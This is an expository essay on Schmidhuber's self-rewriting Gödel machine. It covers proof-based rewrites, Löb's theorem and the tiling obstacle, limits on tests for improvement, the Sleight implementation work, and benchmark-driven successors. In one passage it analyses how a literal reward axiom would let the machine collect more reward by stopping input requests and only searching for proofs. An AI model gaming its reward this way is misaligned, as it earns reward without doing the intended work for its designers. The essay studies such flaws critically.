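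Schmidhuber also discusses Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. It shows that no program can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, such as returning 0 for every input, unless all such functions have the property or none do. Schmidhuber writes that, on an extreme reading, only trivial improvements might then be provably useful. He replies that the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a Gödel machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited life. The theorem also rules out only a method that works for every program, while the machine needs a proof about one *switchprog*. Such proofs can be short, as with the four-instruction loop.

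Manuel Blum's 1967 speed-up theorem shows that certain specially constructed problems have no fastest program. For every program that solves such a problem, another is far faster on all but a finite number of inputs. Blum later showed that no general method turns each program into a significantly faster one. A Gödel machine working on one of these problems could always be improved, but it would have no reliable way to find the improvement. This may not matter if the machine runs for a limited time, since the faster program may be faster only on inputs that the machine would never have time to read.

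The machine may change its axioms, for example by adding theorems it has derived from them. This shortens later proofs but does not make anything new provable. The machine can also use *state2theorem* to add facts about its inputs that no axiom implies. It acquires no new principles of reasoning this way, unless the designer has allowed it to accept certain inputs as theorems. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026), a speculative preprint, is therefore not quite right to conclude that the machine never gets beyond what its starting axioms imply.

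### Why the lever proof works

In Schmidhuber's easiest case, the machine should stop AIXI(t,l)'s preparation phase and start pressing a lever that gives reward. The proof has to show that pressing the lever is better than continuing, counting every rewrite the searcher might find later if it continues.

Suppose the axioms imply that no behaviour can earn more than 1 unit per cycle, and that pressing the lever earns exactly 1. A million cycles remain. The *switchprog* needs 10 cycles to take over and then presses the lever in every cycle, so it earns 999,990 units. If the machine carries on, it earns nothing until it has proved another target theorem and run *check()* again. If *check()* alone takes 300 cycles, carrying on earns at most 999,700 units, so switching is better.

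The ceiling of 1 unit applies to every program the searcher might find, so the proof does not need to examine any of them.

This proof depends heavily on the lever giving the maximum reward the axioms allow. Suppose pressing it earned 0.99 units per cycle while the axioms still allowed 1. With a million cycles left, the *switchprog* would earn about 989,990 units, but the upper limit for carrying on would still be 999,700. The proof would work only with fewer than about 29,000 cycles left, when the 290 cycles saved outweigh the loss of 0.01 units per cycle. With a million left, the machine would have to prove that the searcher will not find anything better, even if nothing better exists.

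### A faster searcher and the clock

Schmidhuber's other easy case is a rewrite that makes a subroutine of the proof searcher run twice as fast. The obvious proof that this rewrite is useful is that the faster searcher tests the same proof techniques in the same order, so it finds every later rewrite sooner and the machine benefits from each one for longer.

This assumes that a technique produces the same proof whenever it runs. But techniques can read the clock, and Schmidhuber points out that the same technique may produce different proofs when started at different times.

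Suppose one technique reads the clock when it starts. If the reading is a multiple of 1,000, it prints a proof for a valuable rewrite B, and otherwise it stops. With the old searcher, it starts at cycle 8,000,000 and the machine carries out B. With the faster searcher, it starts at cycle 6,200,150 and stops without a proof. The faster machine may have to wait for a later phase, and may never find B. If B would have doubled the reward for the rest of the machine's life, the reward lost by missing it far exceeds the gain from faster search.

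No designer would write such a technique, but BIOPS eventually tries every program that is short enough. To prove the speed-up useful, the machine has to rule out this kind of accident for every program the searcher will run. Simulating both searchers would show whether the speed-up is useful, but it takes as long as the search itself.

The machine also cannot dismiss the accident as unlikely. The expected value in the utility formula averages over what the environment might do, but a searcher's output on given inputs is a fixed fact about its code. The standard axioms of probability do not assign odds to such facts.

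A more careful rewrite could use the faster subroutine but start every technique at the same cycle as before, giving the saved cycles to the policy. The clock readings would then stay the same. But techniques can also read the software's text, which the rewrite has changed, and the policy's working storage, which may differ because the policy has more time to compute. Schmidhuber's simple example therefore has a simple proof only if the designer restricts what techniques may read, for instance by letting them use the clock only to choose t1.

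### Must the first rewrite beat all later ones?

In 2010, users of LessWrong discussed whether the proof search would ever end. One user reasoned that the value of continuing the search already includes all the improvements the machine could make later. A rewrite that beats continuing would therefore probably look like an immediate jump to the best possible behaviour. In the lever example, the machine can find a proof of such a rewrite. In a more complex task, the best strategy may be uncomputable, or the axioms may not be enough to prove that it is best. The same user found nothing in Schmidhuber's writings to show that the search would end in such cases.

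The argument is right about rewrites that end the search. A rewrite that keeps the searcher, like one version of program A in the earlier example, does not have to beat later rewrites, but the machine does have to prove that the change will not hinder them. The faster subroutine shows how hard that can be, since changing anything a proof technique reads may change what the searcher finds.

Another participant objected that the machine could not use the RSA cipher, even provisionally, without a proof that it is unbreakable, and nobody has such a proof. The designer can avoid this problem by adding an axiom that gives the probability of an attacker breaking the cipher. The machine could then weigh the risk, as it does with the unknown copying time, but only because the designer had anticipated the question.

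The participant who raised the first objection also proposed an alternative with two programs. One, O, acts in the environment and at first does nothing. The other, M, lists proofs and replaces O with another program O′ whenever it proves that O′ has a higher expected utility. M stops when it has proved that the current O is the best possible. M never changes itself. The proposer argued that this restriction loses little, because a Gödel machine might need a century to find its first rewrite, and M could use the same century to find an O that modifies itself. M would also find many easy speed-ups of O without reasoning about its own proofs.

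As in HSEARCH, no part of this design can change the time that M uses, so a fruitless search reduces the reward for as long as it lasts. The comparison between O and O′ is also ambiguous. It could cover what each would earn if M never replaced it, in which case M might accept an O′ that earns slightly more but uses up the storage M needs for its next proof. If it also includes later replacements, M has to predict its own future proofs, which the design was meant to avoid.

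### Löb's theorem

Because formulas and proofs can be coded as numbers, a formal system with enough arithmetic can express "this system proves A" for any statement A. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "if this system proves A, then A" only if it can prove A itself.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem in a few steps:

1. Suppose a system S proves "if S proves A, then A".
2. Add "not A" to S as a further axiom, and call the result S+. Since A is false in S+, the conditional implies that S does not prove A.
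3. If S does not prove A, adding "not A" cannot lead to a contradiction. S+ can carry out this reasoning too, so S+ proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, S+ must then be inconsistent.
5. Adding "not A" to S therefore leads to a contradiction, which means that S proves A.

If A is the statement 0 = 1, the conditional amounts to "S is consistent", and a consistent S cannot prove it.

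Under Löb's theorem, a machine that has proved A can still act on A. But it cannot prove in advance that whatever it, or another program using the same system, proves later will be true.

### Successors that use the same proof system

This causes trouble for a program that wants to build its own successor. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) call an agent "tiling" if its decision system approves building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the design repeats. Their most straightforward way of building one from formal proofs ran into a problem they named the Löbian obstacle.

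Fallenstein and Soares, who like Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), show the obstacle in a small model in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014). In their model, an agent makes one observation and takes one action. A fallback policy gives it a default action for every observation. A component called the suggester may propose a different action, with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof, takes the proposed action if the proof is valid, and otherwise takes the default. Anyone who trusts the proof system can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback policy.

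Suppose the proposed action installs a new version of the agent with the same design. From the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will either take its default action or act on a proof that another action is at least as good. To conclude that the successor will do well, the agent must also infer that what the successor has proved is true. If both use the same proof system, this inference requires the conditional from Löb's theorem for every observation and action.

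The argument fails when the proof system is standard set theory, so the agent cannot use it to justify even an obviously safe successor. Adding the conditional as an axiom makes the system inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, the system would then even prove that the successor's default is the worst possible action in every situation. The agent could avoid the general step by working out what the successor does for each possible observation, but there are about 10^30 possible 100-bit observations.

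Limiting the length of proofs does not by itself remove the obstacle. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited memory and processing speed.

One partial solution uses a series of proof systems. System 0 is standard set theory. System 1 adds axioms stating that whatever system 0 proves is true, system 2 does the same for system 1, and so on. An agent that uses system 7 can justify a successor that uses system 6. After seven rewrites the agent has reached system 0 and can't justify another rewrite this way. Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory.

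They think an earlier result of Fallenstein's is more promising. It provides an infinite sequence of sound systems, each of which can prove that the next is right whenever it proves that some checkable condition holds at every time step, such as "for every n, the machine has not destroyed the world by step n". An agent can move along this sequence indefinitely.

To use the sequence, the agent has to express "the new action is at least as good as the default" as a statement of this kind. Fallenstein and Soares assume that the utility of each step lies between 0 and 1, and that the steps have fixed weights with a finite sum. The statement then becomes the claim that, at every step, the utility the new action has produced so far plus the most it could still produce is at least what the default has produced by any step. This corresponds to Schmidhuber's relaxed target theorem, with ≥. The strict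 version does not fit because it requires a step by which the new action's lead has become too large to lose, and the sequence does not cover claims that such a step exists.

### The button that nobody presses

An agent that can trust its future proofs without restriction has a different problem. Suppose its only goal is that someone presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step it can press or wait, and waiting leaves it in the same situation. If it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later still. Trusting that proof, the agent concludes that waiting is as good as pressing. The same argument applies at every step, so the agent never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

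An agent that uses standard set theory cannot justify waiting in this way, so it takes its default action and presses the button. Here the Löbian obstacle protects the agent. Fallenstein and Soares warn that a solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. One attempted solution, a system by Paul Christiano and others that reasons with probabilities instead of proofs, has almost the same paradox.

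A Gödel machine has no axiom that lets it trust its future proofs. The strict target theorem also works against waiting, because a machine whose present software presses the button would have to prove that waiting is better, and waiting is at best equally good. With a known lifetime, the argument for waiting fails at the last cycle, though a machine that uses the relaxed theorem might still wait until then.

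### Which difficulties the comparison removes

Fallenstein and Soares apply both problems to Gödel machines. They describe a Gödel machine as an agent whose fallback is to turn itself into an identical agent with the same fallback. They argue that the machine cannot prove that a new Gödel machine with the same proof system is consistent. They also argue that it cannot rule out that its own system is inconsistent, and an inconsistent machine might accept any proposal, including the best possible one. Carrying on unchanged might therefore be the best choice by accident, so the machine cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better.

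The lever is a counterexample to the objection about carrying on, because even an inconsistent machine cannot earn more than the ceiling of 1 unit per cycle or complete another rewrite in fewer than 300 cycles. The proof for the lever therefore holds whether or not the machine's system is consistent. The objection does apply where the ceiling is well above what the rewrite earns.

The objection about the new machine also has an exception. A participant in the 2010 discussion noticed that a Gödel machine avoids some of the Löbian difficulties because it compares the new design with the old one. Suppose a rewrite adds 0.2 units to every cycle and the searcher continues exactly as before. The searcher then finds the same proofs at the same cycles with or without the rewrite, so any mistake caused by a wrong proof occurs in both cases and cancels out. The machine only has to prove that it gains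 0.2 units per cycle and that everything else is the same, so it does not have to trust its future proofs.

The cancellation requires the rewrite to leave unchanged everything that proof techniques read, including the timing of the search. A rewrite that speeds up the searcher cannot meet this condition, because the old and new searchers may find different proofs. The machine then has to show that the new searcher's proofs will lead to good rewrites, which is the Löbian obstacle. It also has to prove an upper bound on what the old searcher would have achieved. It can do this if the ceiling on reward is low enough, but not by assuming that its own proofs are true.

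The series of proof systems solves only half of this problem. A machine that uses system 7 can trust a successor that uses system 6, but it cannot prove that system 7 is consistent, so it cannot prove a limit on what it might achieve by carrying on. The rewrites that improve the proof searcher, which set the Gödel machine apart from HSEARCH, are therefore the hardest to justify.

Some later work gives up the requirement of proof. According to Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's *Understanding Trust* (2025), Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not affect agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents tile. The paper sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. A machine built on these results would no longer be a Gödel machine in Schmidhuber's sense, since it would change itself without a proof.

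### Tests for improvement in general

Proof is only one way of deciding whether to accept a rewrite. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask what any automatic test can achieve. Such a test, which they call a gate, takes the current program p and a candidate q, and always halts with a decision to accept or reject q. Their deliberately simple score for a program is 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A sound gate accepts only candidates that score higher than p, and a complete gate accepts every candidate that does.

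No gate is both sound and complete. Let p be a program that outputs 0, and let q be a program that runs the gate on the pair (p, q), then outputs 0 if the gate accepts q and 1 if the gate rejects it. The program q can refer to itself for the same reason that a program can print its own text. If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0, the same as p, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1 and the gate has missed an improvement, so it is not complete.

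The problem remains even if the gate only has to find one improvement in a list of candidates, or if it may use randomness and be wrong up to a third of the time. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result about single candidates comes close to restating Rice's theorem. The candidate q adds a concrete example, and the result about lists goes further.

They use the Gödel machine as the standard example of a gate that is sound but not complete. The machine can list every improvement it can prove by listing all proofs. No program can list every true improvement, because that would involve confirming that certain programs never output 1, however long they run. If the machine missed only finitely many improvements, someone could complete its list by adding them, so it must miss infinitely many. It may still find infinitely many others, and the result does not show whether a particular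 machine finds any. The claim of soundness assumes that the axioms are true.

The impossibility disappears when the score has a time limit and the gate considers a finite number of candidates. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the gate can run every candidate for that long and accept the first that scores higher than the current program. The contrary program q no longer works, because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes more than 1,000 steps.

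A Gödel machine with a known lifetime has a time limit of this kind. But the gate needs more steps than the programs it tests, and a machine that runs for only one lifetime cannot spare them. The machine needs proofs that are shorter than the runs they describe, and no general result guarantees that such proofs exist for a useful rewrite.

Shortening the time limit makes testing faster but introduces another problem. Moser and colleagues describe a series of programs for a set of tasks, say ten. The initial program solves all ten, but too slowly for the limit, so the gate gives it a score of 0. Each update makes one more task fast enough to count but leaves the program unable to solve another. Every update passes the gate because it raises the score, which reaches 5 after five updates, while the number of tasks the program can solve at any speed falls from ten to five. A utility that adds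 up all rewards to the end of the machine's life avoids this, but a designer who shortened the sum to make proofs easier would bring the problem back.

The test also needs information that the machine may be unable to produce for itself. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* considers a learner that asks a teacher about an unknown rule and must determine when it can do without the teacher. If someone supplies the possible rules and a finite list of questions that tells them all apart, the learner can identify the right rule and prove that it has finished. With N possible rules, it needs at most N − 1 questions. But when the rules are given as programs, no general procedure can produce such a list from their text, even for only two programs. If the two always give the same answers, a search for a question that separates them never ends. Similarly, pressing the lever any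 number of times does not let a Gödel machine prove that nothing else gives more than 1 unit per cycle. That limit has to follow from the axioms that the designer supplied.

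## From 2011: attempts to build the machine

A Gödel machine needs axioms that describe one particular computer. Bas Steunebrink, a postdoctoral researcher in Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA, set out with Schmidhuber to build a Gödel machine on a virtual machine, a program that imitates a computer. They wrote the virtual machine themselves and invented a programming language for it whose programs can read and change themselves while they run. They reported on the work in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, a six-page paper in the conference proceedings *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks (2011).

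Their program has three parts: a policy, a proof searcher, and a scheduler that switches the processor between them. Until the first rewrite, the proof searcher takes a fixed share of the processor's time, 50% in their example. They call adding a proof searcher to an existing program "always harmless" because a computer twice as fast makes up for the lost time. But the policy would also run faster on that computer without the proof searcher, so adding the proof searcher still slows it down.

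### A target theorem without a switch bit

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber found three obstacles to programming the original design. The sum over future cycles was awkward to compute. The target theorem did not show how *switchbit* and *switchprog* are connected, so it was unclear what a 0 at cycle t1 would lead to. It was also not obvious where in its state the machine stores the lifetime T, the reward function and its knowledge of the environment.

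Their solution uses continuations, a standard idea in programming languages. A running program normally keeps a call stack, a record of which subroutines it is in the middle of and where it has to return. A continuation is roughly the opposite, a record of what the program still has to do, such as "run A, then run B, and depending on the result run C or D". The machine leaves C and D unexpanded until B has run, because B's result determines which one comes next.

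The new utility function takes a state s and a continuation c. Leaving out some subscripts, it is

u(s, c) = E[ r(s, env) + E[ u(s′, c′) ] ]

Here r(s, env) is the reward in state s, and s′ and c′ are the state and the continuation after the machine executes the first instruction of c. The inner average covers the possible results of that instruction. The outer average covers the possible models of the environment, which the machine stores in s along with their probabilities. The function then calls itself on s′ and c′, and the calculation stops when no instructions remain. Most instructions have only one possible result and bring no reward, so the formula usually reduces to a sum of a few rewards and many zeros.

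The target theorem becomes

u(s, {wait until t; *switchprog*}) > u(s, {scheduler})

In words, waiting until time t and then running *switchprog* is worth more than letting the scheduler carry on, which includes searching for other rewrites. Each side of the inequality specifies the program that runs, so the theorem no longer depends on what some instruction does with an edited bit. A *switchprog* must end by starting a scheduler, either the old one or a replacement, because otherwise the continuation runs out and the machine's life ends.

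### Instructions in place of clock cycles

The new formula omits both T and the clock. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber explain that each time step in the original sum stood for the execution of an elementary instruction, not a clock tick. They argue that because every instruction takes time, a machine that can represent its future instructions can also represent its future time.

The instruction count and the cycle count agree on the idealised hardware of the 2003 report, which performs one operation per cycle. They differ when instructions take different numbers of cycles. Suppose a machine has 1,000,000 cycles left and can choose between two policies. One earns 1 unit every 100 instructions, and each instruction takes one cycle. The other earns 1 unit every 50 instructions, and each takes four cycles. The second policy earns twice as much per instruction, but by the end of the machine's life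 it has earned 5,000 units, while the first has earned 10,000.

The formula can still give the right answer if the machine's models include how far the environment advances during each instruction, and if both continuations end at the right point. This requires knowing the duration of every instruction. The original design included these durations in its axioms, but the paper does not explain how the designer of the new version would supply them. The new version keeps the clock only in the instruction to wait until t.

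### Two ways to look for the proof

The theorem leaves open how the searcher looks for a proof, and the "family" in the paper's title refers to this choice.

One way is for the searcher to generate a candidate *switchprog*, perhaps by applying the kind of optimisation that compilers use, and pick a time t far enough ahead to leave room for evaluating it. The searcher copies the machine's state and runs both continuations on the copy, where they can do no damage. If it finds before t that the inequality is true, the machine replaces its current state with the copy, waits until t and switches. If the inequality is false, or t has passed, the searcher tries another candidate.

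The other way starts from the axioms, as BIOPS does. Hybrids of the two are possible.

The machine cannot run both continuations to the end within its own lifetime, so even if the searcher starts from a candidate, which sounds more practical, it still needs proofs much shorter than the runs they describe. The copy also cannot contain the real environment, only the machine's models of it.

The paper defines utility and specifies where the state holds the reward function and the environment models. It doesn't list axioms or report any proof or rewrite by the machine. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber write that, in the long run, the Gödel machine should be programmed in assembly language, whose instructions correspond closely to those of the processor. It could then work alongside any compiled program, and it could inspect itself without any added mechanism, because ordinary computers keep programs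 and data in the same memory. But the designer would first have to write axioms for the processor's whole instruction set.

### Sleight

Their next publication, *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation*, is a chapter in Wang and Goertzel's *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). More than half of the chapter is about systems that can inspect themselves, including nested interpreters. An interpreter is a program that reads and runs another program. Some languages, such as Scheme, are well suited to interpreters written in the language they interpret, and two of these, one running inside the other, would be enough to run a Gödel machine's scheduler. The 2011 paper had already mentioned this technique as a rather inefficient alternative to a special virtual machine.

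In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, an interview with Luke Muehlhauser that MIRI published in 2013, Steunebrink describes Sleight, the virtual machine on which he was building the Gödel machine. A compiler translates Scheme into Sleight's own code. A program running on Sleight can read and change the virtual machine's internal registers, which include the call stack and the values of all variables. Since Sleight stores all code in variables, the program can also read and change its own text. It can do the same to other running programs. A program can easily cripple itself this way, but according to Steunebrink it cannot crash the virtual machine.

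A program must also be able to inspect itself at the right moment. Steunebrink contrasts Sleight with a machine that may adjust its own registers only at two o'clock every night. Sleight divides its work into very small blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them, which gives about 50 million opportunities to interrupt it each second on an ordinary desktop computer. The scheduler can use the same mechanism to switch between the policy and the proof searcher.

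Interruptions also help with a problem *state2theorem* has to work around, which is that some variables change while a program is reading them. By default, inspecting a process in Sleight stops it, so its call stack and variables don't change. The programmer can instead have Sleight resume the process at once and keep a pointer to its state, which lets a program observe the changes caused by its own observation.

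Self-inspection also leads to a regress. For a program to inspect the state of the interpreter running it, a second interpreter must run the first, and inspecting the second requires a third, and so on without end. Programmers call this a reflective tower. Steunebrink objects that in an infinite tower the rules of the whole machine would have no foundation, or would be circular. Sleight instead has a single interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states. To go up a level, it takes a state off the stack and continues from there. To go down, it puts its current state on the stack. Steunebrink and Muehlhauser call the result a "reflective bungalow", and Steunebrink credits the underlying idea to two systems of the 1980s, Brown and Blond. With this design, a Gödel machine's axioms only have to describe one interpreter.

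### What the interpreter leaves out

In 2013 Steunebrink was working on the operational semantics of Sleight, the rules for how each instruction changes the machine's state, and encoding them in a program that Sleight itself runs. These rules, which Steunebrink calls extremely simple, serve as Schmidhuber's function F and the hardware axioms. A real processor has hundreds of instructions, many with special cases, and its makers do not publish everything about how it works. The designer of an interpreter chooses its rules, so axioms can state them briefly and exactly, provided the interpreter has no bugs.

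The rules do not include the time the real processor needs. The four-instruction loop that ran for 1,000 cycles would also take exactly 1,000 steps on an interpreter with the same instructions, or 20 microseconds at 50 million steps a second. But a step takes longer when the processor has to fetch data from slow memory. If the operating system gives the processor to another program for ten milliseconds in the middle of the loop, the same 1,000 steps take about 500 times as long. The proof that the loop takes 1,000 steps is correct in every case, but it cannot guarantee that a robot will brake within a millisecond.

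To reason about seconds, the machine would need further axioms bounding how long a step can take. These would have to describe the processor and the operating system, something the interpreter was supposed to make unnecessary. They could also be false, like the axiom for copying storage in the earlier example. Assembly language would remove the interpreter but not the whole problem. An instruction set defines what each instruction does, but on modern processors the number of cycles an instruction takes also depends on what the processor has just done.

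Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that the technical problem of letting a system inspect itself at any time could be considered solved, but that the Gödel machine itself was ongoing work, on which he was collaborating with MIRI. He named two obstacles, the first of which was Löb's theorem. The second was that existing proof-finding programs normally assume that whatever they reason about stays the same in the meantime, whereas a Gödel machine's proof searcher has limited resources and has to reason about a running program that includes itself. He was "not too optimistic" that someone could program a Gödel machine, start it and simply wait. He was also developing a different kind of self-improving system that people would supervise and correct as it grew.

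No full implementation of Schmidhuber's design appears to exist as of October 2026. The published work produced a virtual machine suited to running one and a clearer target theorem, but no axioms from which a running program proved that it should rewrite itself.

### Benchmarks in place of proofs

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 use the Gödel machine's name but not its axioms. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites a coding agent, changing only the program that lets the agent's language model read files, edit code and run tests. It tests each new version on a benchmark and picks the parent of the next version from an archive. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) reports that the agent's score on a subset of SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%.

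The rule for picking a parent does not take the cost of the search into account. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, gives the probability as proportional to

σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c)

where s is the agent's benchmark score, c is the number of children it already has, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has nine children has about the same chance as one that solves 20% and has none. The number of children spreads the attempts over the archive, but it does not measure time or money. A version that solves one more task and takes three times as long gets a higher score. Resources matter only when running out of them makes the agent fail, for example when a task fills up the amount of text that the model can take in.

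The system limits testing by trying each new version on 10 tasks first, moving on to about 60 only if the version clears a threshold, and testing only the strongest on 200. This reduces the computation needed for the search, but it does not make the system any less likely to choose a rewrite that takes a lot of computation.

The omission matters because the results seem to depend heavily on how many versions the system tries. In Rong He's analysis of the public logs, a typical edit repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. He simulated the search with edits that had no effect on average, and the best score still reached 51% in the median run, close to the real system's 50%. In a run that always continued from the latest working version instead of choosing by score, the best score in 80 iterations was 23.3%, up from 20% at the start. The simulation took its settings from the same logs,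 so it shows only that selection could be enough to explain the rise. But if selection accounts for most of the improvement, the improvement depends mainly on making many attempts, and no version's score reflects how many were made.

The Huxley Gödel Machine judges an agent partly by its descendants, which is closer to Schmidhuber's idea that a rewrite should get credit for the later rewrites it makes possible. For each agent it counts the tasks that the agent and its descendants have solved and failed, draws a random number from a distribution with the mean

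(1 + successes) / (2 + successes + failures)

and continues from the agent with the highest draw. With 30 successes and 18 failures, the mean is 62%, whether the 48 tests took a minute or a week.

Darzi and colleagues compared the Huxley rule with one of their own, which predicts how good an edit will be before testing it. They gave every method the same number of test runs, 9,280 on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, and 8,496 on HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems. On 145 Polyglot exercises that the search had not used, with the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Huxley rule reached 64.0% and theirs 65.2%, up from 57.4%. They report the budget of test runs beside the scores, and it determines when a search must stop, but neither rule uses it to choose between versions.

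Whether two budgets are equal depends on what the experimenter counts. On Polyglot, the Huxley rule used its test runs on 144 new versions. The method of Darzi and colleagues requested 96 edits from the language model to train its predictor, then eight at each of 24 steps, for 288 in all. It tested only one of each eight. The extra requests take time and money but do not count towards the 9,280.

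## Is the machine's running time part of its model of the world?

The Darwin and Huxley Gödel Machines have no description of the computer they run on, so they cannot work out how long they will take. Schmidhuber's design can, because its axioms cover the hardware. A design can represent the environment changing while the machine thinks without representing the machine's own computer as an object in the world that uses power, wears out and takes up room, or the reverse. Whether Schmidhuber's axioms put running time inside the machine's model of the world depends on whether such a model needs only the first or both.

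### One clock for machine and environment

In the equation s(t) = F(s(t−1), Env(t−1)), t indexes the states of both the machine and the environment. The environment may therefore change during every cycle of proof search, and the machine can derive the number of cycles from its hardware axioms. Two of Schmidhuber's rules about inputs seem to weaken this connection.

Under one rule, the input variable *x* changes only when the machine requests new input. The environment keeps changing in the meantime, whereas Hutter's environment waits for the machine. Suppose a robot reads that a wall is 50 centimetres away while moving towards it at 1 centimetre per 1,000 cycles. If it then computes for 40,000 cycles without requesting another input, *x* still holds 50, but the wall is 10 centimetres away. The motors keep running during this time because the output variable *y* also keeps its last value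 until a program changes it. If the environment axioms include the robot's speed, the machine can prove where the wall is without requesting new input.

If Schmidhuber's example of a reward axiom is taken literally, the same rule can give the machine more reward for searching for proofs than for acting. The axiom adds 3 to the cumulative reward in every cycle in which two particular input bits are both 1. If those bits belong to *x*, they keep their values until the next request. A machine that has just read 11 could stop requesting inputs, search for proofs for 10,000 cycles, and collect 30,000 units. If it had requested an input every 10 cycles and half of them had been 11, it would have collected only about 15,000.

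A designer can prevent this by counting the reward only in the cycle in which an input arrives. The 10,000 cycles of uninterrupted search then earn nothing, while 1,000 requests in the same period earn about 1,500 units. A shared clock therefore doesn't by itself ensure that time spent thinking reduces the machine's reward. The reward axioms also have to base the reward on what happens in the environment, not on the machine's last observation of it.

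The other rule requires delays between inputs long enough to copy each one into storage. A four-instruction loop that copies 64 bits at a time takes 128 cycles to copy a 2,048-bit input. This delay doesn't depend on how close the machine is to finishing a proof. The rule limits how often the machine can receive input, but not how fast the world can change between inputs.

### A framework in which neither side waits

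*Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, by the University of Bonn computer scientists Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers, uses no requests. They call Hutter's arrangement "locally synchronous", meaning that the agent and the environment each have their own time, and these times connect only when one passes a symbol to the other. The agent cannot tell whether its latest perception took a second or a billion years to produce.

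In the "globally synchronous" framework, the agent and the environment are both Moore machines, which have a finite number of states. In every cycle, a Moore machine reads one input symbol, looks up its next state in a table, and outputs the symbol assigned to that state. Each machine's output is the other's input in the next cycle. An agent that needs many cycles for a calculation still outputs a symbol in each one, even if it only repeats the last symbol.

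Suppose two agents each drive a vehicle that covers a metre per cycle. Both brake when they see an obstacle, but one takes two cycles to respond and the other takes five. In Hutter's model they get the same score, because they take the same action in the same turn. In the synchronous framework, the slower agent's vehicle starts braking three metres later. Zimmermann and colleagues use this difference to distinguish adaptation, in which an agent finds a better action for the same situation, from self-improvement, in which it finds the same action more quickly. Hutter's model can represent adaptation, but not self-improvement in this sense.

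They then define a "Gödel agent" by its scores alone. For each environment, an agent's loss is the difference between its score and the best score that any agent in a given family achieves there. A Gödel agent is one whose largest loss is as small as possible. Suppose the family has three agents:

| Agent | Score in environment 1 | Score in environment 2 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 7 |
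| B | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 6 |

The best scores are 10 and 9, so B is the Gödel agent, although it is not the best in either environment.

A Gödel machine need not be a Gödel agent. A score that covers the agent's whole run includes all the cycles spent on fruitless search, while Schmidhuber's Theorem 4.1 covers only the time from t1 onward. A Gödel agent also does not need proofs or axioms. Zimmermann and colleagues remark that, seen from outside, it is just a "bit mixer", and they leave its exact relationship to the Gödel machine open.

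They also leave the treatment of physical space for later work, including how many states fit into a given volume and how long it takes to reach distant storage. In a preliminary simulation, they tested 100,000 random agents of each size in 500 random environments. The estimated minimum loss fell as the agents gained states, though by less and less. But the test did not penalize extra states, so it does not show how large an agent should be when storage takes up space and takes time to reach.

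### The computer outside the world

Schmidhuber also treats time more fully than space. The machine's state *s* and the environment's state *Env* belong to separate sets, and the function *F* that connects them is "hardwired". A *switchprog* may overwrite all of *s* except the parts that only the hardware may write, such as the clock and the input cells. The environment axioms only restrict which inputs *x* the environment produces in response to the machine's outputs *y*. In this description, machine and environment affect each other only through *x* and *y*, and no axiom gives the computer a location.

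A participant in the 2010 LessWrong discussion complained that AIXI and proof-searching designs like the Gödel machine treat programs as if they ran outside the universe, so a robot could destroy its own hardware with its mining claws. Suppose a robot earns 1 unit for each tonne of ore. One seam holds 3,000 tonnes, and another, under the shed that houses the robot's computer, holds 5,000. The hardware axioms don't include the computer's dependence on the shed, so the machine can prove that digging there is worth 2,000 units more. If the shed collapses after 1,000 tonnes and destroys the computer, the machine earns 2,000 units less than it would have from the other seam.

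Schmidhuber's design partly answers this question, because the lifetime T can depend on what the machine does, as it does for his robot looking for gasoline. If a machine's digging could bring down its shed, a designer can add the axiom that the machine's life ends if the shed collapses, and the machine can then prove that it should dig elsewhere. But T only describes when the machine's life ends, so partial damage, such as a falling beam damaging half the storage, would need different axioms.

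The machine's computation can also affect the environment without any output. Suppose a robot's computer runs on the same gasoline as its motor. The robot uses 1 litre an hour, plus 0.1 litres an hour when the computer works at full speed, so ten litres last just over nine hours. If the axioms include computing time but describe an environment that responds only to outputs, they imply that the fuel lasts ten hours, and a robot that sets off for a depot nine and a half hours away runs out before it arrives. The reward axioms can subtract a penalty for each instruction, but this does not lower the fuel level in the model.

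These gaps come mostly from the example axioms. The function F takes Env as one of its arguments, so the general equation allows the environment to alter any part of the machine's state. The hardware axioms could begin with the condition "if the shed is standing and the tank is not empty", and the environment axioms could make fuel consumption depend on all of s. But this would make proofs harder. Proving that the four-instruction loop takes 1,000 cycles would also require proving that nothing in the environment disturbs the computer during those cycles, which might depend on the weather, people nearby, and the robot's own digging.

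Another participant in the 2010 discussion pointed out a further consequence of the proposed split between an acting program O and an unchanging proof searcher M. If M's model of the world included its own hardware, M would have to consider what happens when O modifies M, and so would have to reason about itself after all.

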